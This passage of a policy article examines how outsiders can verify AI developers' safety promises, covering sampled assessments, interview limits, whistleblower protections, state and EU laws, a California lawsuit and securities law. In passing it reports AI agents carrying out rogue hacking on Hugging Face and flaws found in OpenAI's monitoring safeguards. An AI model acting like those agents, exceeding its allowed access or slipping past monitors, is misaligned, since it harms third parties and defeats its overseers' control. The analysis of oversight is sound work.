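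A small team of assessors can partly make up for its size by talking to the right people. Suppose Larkfield makes 500 safety decisions a year, one of which is to skip a promised test, and its assessors have time to examine 50 chosen at random. They have a 10 percent chance of examining the decision to skip the test. Suppose also that three engineers know about it, and each has a 30 percent chance of mentioning it in a private interview. If the assessors talk to all three, and each decides independently, they have a 66 percent chance of hearing about it.

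If Larkfield lets them interview only one of the three, the chance falls to 30 percent, or less if Larkfield picks the engineer least likely to talk. OpenAI's rules create this kind of problem. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that interviews help assessors find their blind spots. She also complained that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where a cancelled test might come up in passing.

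Another objection is that the companies choose their own reviewers. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI often approves the individual members of a review team too. An AI company that disliked a report could invite someone else next time. In the Gujarat experiment, the same audit firms reported more pollution at factories assigned to them at random than at factories that had hired them.

METR can reply that it does not take payment for its assessments. AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, so it still has something to lose. But there is some evidence that it can influence the companies. In May, after reviewing part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said that it expected the company to change the public version along the lines discussed in the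 review. METR also showed little sign of favouring Anthropic when it reported, just before the company sold shares and while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown, that the company's progress had doubled in speed.

Goodfire's independence is more doubtful because it will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers. According to a report cited by thezvi, OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire apparently turned the offer down. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose such financial ties, that contract terms be standardized so companies cannot shop around for the most lenient auditor, and that people who move between AI companies and auditors face waiting periods.

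Inspections can also give false reassurance about things nobody inspected. If Apollo finds no sign that OpenAI's models work against the company, newspapers may report that OpenAI passed its safety inspection, even though Apollo did not check whether OpenAI ran the tests it had promised. The October review of OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness they found in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received.

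Listing on the first page of a report its assurance level, its exclusions and the effect of any redactions would reduce this danger. Waiting for perfect inspections would be worse, because outsiders would have only the company's own account in the meantime.

### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing without the employer's permission, so the company doesn't control what the report covers. This makes whistleblowers especially valuable when managers are hiding an omission. But they may misunderstand what they saw or have a grudge, and they often cannot take documents with them. Their accounts are most convincing when several people describe the same event independently, or when an investigator can use them to find the relevant record.

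People who speak up take a serious risk. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation. The stated reason was that they had shared information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. thezvi argues that, whether or not they were justified, the firings may discourage others from talking to assessors. All three researchers have criticised the new agreements. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had already promised much more.

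California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with authority over the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

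SB 53 could protect a safety tester at Larkfield who reported a cancelled test to the attorney general. It might not protect an engineer who schedules chips and reported that the safety team's share had gone to a product, because managing risk is not that engineer's job. It does not protect a tester who goes to a journalist, or even to an embedded assessor, although other employment laws may help.

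### What the laws require

The main laws mostly work by requiring AI developers to publish plans and punishing them for false statements. None of them requires a developer to spend a particular amount on safety or to withhold a dangerous model for a particular time.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Does it compel spending? | Does it compel disclosure? | Does it punish false claims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
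| California's SB 53 | In force | No | Yes: safety plans, risk summaries and serious incidents | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, with duties starting in 2027 and 2028 | Only the cost of an audit | Yes, including audit summaries | Yes, from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Act in force for these models, Code voluntary | It requires safety work but sets no amount | Yes, mostly to the regulator | Yes, if the false information goes to the regulator |
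| US securities law | In force | No | Yes, for certain facts that matter to investors | Yes |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is far too little to deter Larkfield.

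Suppose Larkfield promises in its framework to run 40 named tests before every release. Skipping three of them would violate SB 53, even if Larkfield never lied about it. If it promises only "appropriate testing", the attorney general would have to argue about what is appropriate. If Larkfield promised 10 percent of its compute in a blog post but left it out of the framework, failing to deliver would not by itself violate SB 53, though a later claim that it had kept the promise might.

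Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, bans material misrepresentations from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their safety frameworks. The state's emergency agency and attorney general will get the full report, and the public will see a redacted summary. The law will also ban retaliation against whistleblowers from 2028. New York required only one audit, when a developer first became large enough, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

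According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the framework must explain how the developer reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. An auditor could therefore ask whether Larkfield had followed its own release procedure, including for a model it never released. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments. Auditors would need less judgment if frameworks contained definite tests and deadlines, but developers write their own frameworks and have a reason to keep them vague.

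California has so far regulated AI auditors instead. One of two laws signed in September 2026 will require them to register with the state, but neither law requires developers to have an audit. Auditors may not have a conflicting financial interest or assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for the audited work at the company in the previous 12 months. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered officials to speed up the laws' implementation and consider placing independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies.

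The European Union comes closest to requiring safety work. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories agree to give the people who manage serious risks appropriate staff, money and computing power. The Code sets no minimum, so a regulator would have to show that a particular budget was inappropriate. Developers send their detailed safety reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only summaries.

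The Act allowed the European Commission to start fining these developers in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of about $33 billion, twice what Anthropic's customers paid in the first half of 2026, that is almost $1 billion. Even with a one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected fine would be nearly $100 million, about twice what Larkfield saves by skipping its tests, but only if the Commission imposed something close to the maximum.

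A federal law could still replace the state rules in the United States. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that by 29 November the attempts to override them were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require independent verification of frontier developers. It originally barred states from adding their own rules on audits, risk disclosure and incident reports, but one of its sponsors has proposed letting more protective state laws survive. Congress had not passed it, and supporters of state and national rules were still arguing about who should regulate AI at a panel in December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

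### Suing over missing safeguards

Older laws can also apply to skipped safety work. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. He alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and made deceptive promises about safety, and he wants a court to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

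OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. It said it has investigated the problem openly and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation. Bonta counts at least 80 incidents. If a court treated each incident as one violation, the penalties for 80 would total only $200,000, although it could count violations differently. An order to install monitoring or surrender profits would matter far more, and would be a rare legal requirement for a particular company to pay for particular safety work.

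The suit followed an attack that Hugging Face had noticed, yet the state still had trouble getting information. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, an attorney general with subpoena power learned less in about two months than an invited assessor might in a week.

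### Claims made to investors

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so its statements about safety now carry a further legal risk. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the documents for a share sale contain a materially false statement, or leave out a fact that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. If Anthropic had invented the training delay described in its prospectus, this law would apply.

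For most later statements, investors rely on Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, and have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the part of the rule on misleading statements, though a half-truth can. If Larkfield were listed and told investors that it had used 10 percent of its compute for safety when it had used 4 percent, they might have a case, but probably not if it had said nothing about the share.

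Courts also tend to dismiss complaints about vague boasts, such as a claim to take safety very seriously. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise Larkfield to replace the 10 percent figure in its annual report with a statement that it devotes substantial resources to safety. Investors would be less likely to receive a false number, but verifiers would lose the definite promise they need.

Employees of listed companies also have a financial incentive to report, which SB 53 does not offer. When a tip leads the Securities and Exchange Commission to impose more than $1 million in penalties, the whistleblower can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected.

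However, securities law protects investors, not the people an AI system might harm. A skipped test matters to a court only if a reasonable investor would have cared about it, and shareholders who sue usually have to show they lost money. If Larkfield skips its tests, saves $50 million and has no accident, its share price may well rise.
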